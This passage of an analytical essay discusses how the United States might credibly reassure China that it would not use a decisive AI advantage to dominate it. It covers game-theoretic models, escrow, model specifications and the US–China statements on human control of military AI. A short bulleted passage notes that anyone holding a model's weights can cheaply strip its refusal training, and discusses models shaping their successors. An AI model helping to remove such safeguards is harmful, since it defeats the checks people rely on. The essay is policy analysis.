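Intentions can also change, which they call the type shift problem, after the game theorist's word for a player's hidden characteristics. An election might bring in more aggressive leaders, or the same leaders might become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. Let d be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive and tramples. China expects to lose dL by waiting and W by attacking, so it waits only if

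$$d \le \frac{W}{L}$$

With the numbers above, the limit is 10%. If each change of president carried a 5% chance of such a turn, the total risk would be just under 10% after two changes and about 14% after three. So China could believe everything the current president says and still decide to attack before the third change.

Patell and Guest's appendix on type shifts uses the same inequality to show how a promise backed by a penalty can fail. But a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive government would also restrain one that became aggressive later. The promise fails only if the new leaders want dominance more than the people who set the penalty expected, or if the promise relied on goodwill. A large enough penalty would deal with both problems, but no one knows how large that is.

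### Why an uncertain rival needs less reassurance

Patell and Guest think real rivals will be easier to reassure than the one in the model. A rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to dominate others.

Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60% chance that, if it is, the United States would get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would then trample China. The overall risk is 12%, slightly above the 10% limit. American reassurance only has to lower the last figure from 40% to 33% to make waiting worthwhile. If China were certain of the first two points, reassurance would have to lower that figure to 10%.

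The promise may not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up in five years needs to believe it only for that long.

This is the most hopeful part of the argument, and the Chinese doubts about superintelligence that Delaney listed support it. So does Mazarr's point that people will still have to test AI's discoveries and manufacture its products, which will probably take years. But a rival's doubts are likely to fade as American AI improves, so the rival would need the most reassurance when the power shift problem had made promises least believable. Washington would do better to start early, when a modest measure might be enough.

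### What the United States could do

Patell and Guest propose using several measures together because they do not expect any single one to be enough. Diplomacy is the easiest to start. Regular talks let a rival hear whether American aims are changing and let Washington find out whether the rival believes what it hears. But Washington could give private assurances without meaning them, and it might not learn that they had failed until an attack began.

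Other remarks can also undo these promises. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". "SI" is short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI. A Chinese official who took this literally would conclude that Trump puts a very high value on dominance and that only an enormous penalty would restrain him.

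A more unusual proposal, from Patell and Guest, is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American models, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. The models would then refuse to help with trampling. The United States has already promised to respect other countries' sovereignty, for example in the UN Charter. Even an imperfect version of the proposal would signal what the United States valued, especially if the rules for changing the specifications were public and strict.

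As a guarantee, it has serious gaps:

- Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove the training that produces refusals. A rival would need proof that nobody had altered the model since inspectors last saw it.
- The rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret models, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power across the country.
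- A model that refuses to plan an invasion could still help with general research that leads to a new weapon, and the weapon would work without the model's consent.
- American models will increasingly help to build their successors, so each model would have to refuse to work on a successor that lacked the principle. A method for fixing an AI's values that firmly could also fix bad ones.

Washington's break with Anthropic over two military uses gives a rival another reason to doubt such promises. A foreign analyst could reasonably expect Washington to respond similarly to a clause on sovereignty if the clause interfered with something the military wanted to do.

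Institutional limits could make a sudden attack harder to order. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of caution, showing more members of Congress the military's most secret weapons programmes, and giving Congress a larger say before the United States strikes first. But presidents have often used force without asking Congress. The Trump administration said it did not need approval for the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme, though some members of Congress disagreed.

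The wording of any new law would matter. One bill that Congress never passed defined a significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. A first strike with AI weapons might fall outside that definition, because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours. New rules for AI weapons could also lead a rival to believe that such weapons were nearly ready, though Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh that risk.

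Escrow comes closest to supplying the penalty the model requires. The United States would deposit something valuable with a third party and forfeit it if it broke its promise. Returning the deposit on a fixed date would not work, because an aggressive government could wait for that date and then attack. Patell and Guest's best answer is to keep a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely as long as the promise lasted, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke it.

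The deposit would have to be worth at least as much to the United States as trampling its rival, so it might have to grow along with the American economy. Patell and Guest also suggest depositing things that AI could not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. An aggressive United States might try to take its deposit back by force, but it would have to overpower the host and the rival at once.

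Two other problems with escrow have become clearer since it was proposed. Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf show that an outside enemy could destroy the chips, which would leave the United States with less to lose by breaking its promise. Escrow would also require putting advanced chips in a place where Washington cannot control who uses them, which American export rules are designed to prevent.

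Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, and systems that would automatically disable important American assets if the United States struck first. Either side might try to fool the sensors these rely on. A missile that shuts itself down when it enters another country's airspace would be easier to build, because it only has to detect its own location. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept escrow or automatic penalties today, and are not sure that it should.

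### Whether restraint concedes too much

Patell and Guest argue that the United States would be reassuring an adversary in its own interest, to avoid a war that would do it extreme harm even if it won. This is their answer to the objection, which some Americans will raise, that the country shouldn't reassure an adversary at all. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the peace with the Soviet Union, even though this reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

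The model supports making such promises. If China would otherwise attack, even an aggressive American government does better with a binding promise, because its payoff is 0 instead of -30. A restrained government gives up nothing it wanted by promising. Schelling's point that a threat also needs an assurance applies here, because China has less reason to heed American warnings about Taiwan if it expects the United States to destroy it anyway.

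Patell and Guest leave a harder version of the objection for later research. Once the United States has a reliable way to bind itself, rivals may press it to make other promises, most obviously about Taiwan. Beijing considers the island part of China, so it could argue that an American model that respects sovereignty must refuse to help defend Taiwan. Washington could say that its promise covers only China's survival. But whoever wrote the specification would still have to give the model some rule about Taiwan, and the United States has tried for decades to avoid stating one.

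Patell and Guest cite three other papers from early 2026 that discuss restraint or related ideas, two from RAND and one from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The papers use "restraint" to mean different things. The mutual pledge in Mazarr's RAND essay, not to attack each other's AI progress, matters most when it comes from the country that is behind, while a promise not to trample matters most when it comes from the country that is ahead.

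The United States and China could exchange the two promises, but China would take the greater risk in accepting. If China broke its promise by sabotaging an American project, the United States would probably survive and could retaliate, whereas China might have no way to respond if the United States broke its promise after gaining a decisive advantage. China therefore has reason to ask for stronger guarantees than it gives. Mazarr accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. He wants them to start with dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

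Frelinger and Mueller, also at RAND, rely less on a rival's trust. They want the United States to make its AI harder to attack and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI weapons. In the model, waiting becomes more attractive to China if an attack would leave it worse off or achieve less. If W rose from 30 to 60, the limit on d would double to 20%. But China would still fear trampling, and stronger American defences might increase that fear.

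CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* uses "restraint" in its older foreign-policy sense of fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy at home. It argues that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence, because nuclear weapons still protect the country. An American government that followed this advice would look less aggressive to its rivals. But the paper also wants the United States to build AI quickly with fewer regulations, which would increase the power that worries those rivals. It notes that American military operations seemed to be increasing, and a month after its publication the United States was at war with Iran.

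### A promise about nuclear weapons

Washington and Beijing have made one public promise of this general kind. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes the White House statement, which also called for care in developing military AI.

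The promise was easy to make. Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan said it did not arise from concern that either country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, and called it "a good place to start" (Free Malaysia Today, *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons*, 2024). In the model's terms, G was close to zero, so even a small penalty would have been enough to deter a breach. If both governments have kept the promise since, they may have had no wish to break it, so their conduct is weak evidence of whether either would keep a promise that prevented it from gaining dominance.

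The statement gave neither side a way to check whether the other was complying. Nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Even an inspector who saw an officer at the controls would not know whether the officer had time to question a computer's recommendation. The commitment also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could let AI detect an incoming attack and propose a response without clearly breaking it.

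Biden left office two months later, which made the statement an early test of the type shift problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Report's *Trump and Xi agree to restrict AI use in military operations* (2026) notes that he also mentioned talks on nuclear proliferation, but his reported remarks do not refer to the 2024 statement. A nuclear strike would presumably count as a major military action, so the new understanding seems to preserve the 2024 promise.

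Bessent's terms are looser than Biden and Xi's promise of human control over one decision. He described human involvement in many decisions, and a commander who approves a machine's list of targets without reading it would still count as involved. Bessent also did not say which actions are major.

The understanding also does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account is vaguer than Bessent's. Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). His wording could refer to accidents with civilian AI as easily as to weapons. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government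 has explained how the arrangement would work.

The two governments can agree on a text when they want to. In September, both published nearly identical sentences on their AI dialogue and incident channel, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets these out together. The missing text in November may mean they had not agreed on the details, or that one did not want to commit.

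The Chinese and American militaries both have reason to prefer loose terms. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Frudd.

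Bessent said the understanding was unrelated to the competition over AI, in which he said the United States must stay ahead. The understanding therefore does not address the fear that Patell and Guest describe. An American president could comply with it while personally approving every step of trampling China. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.
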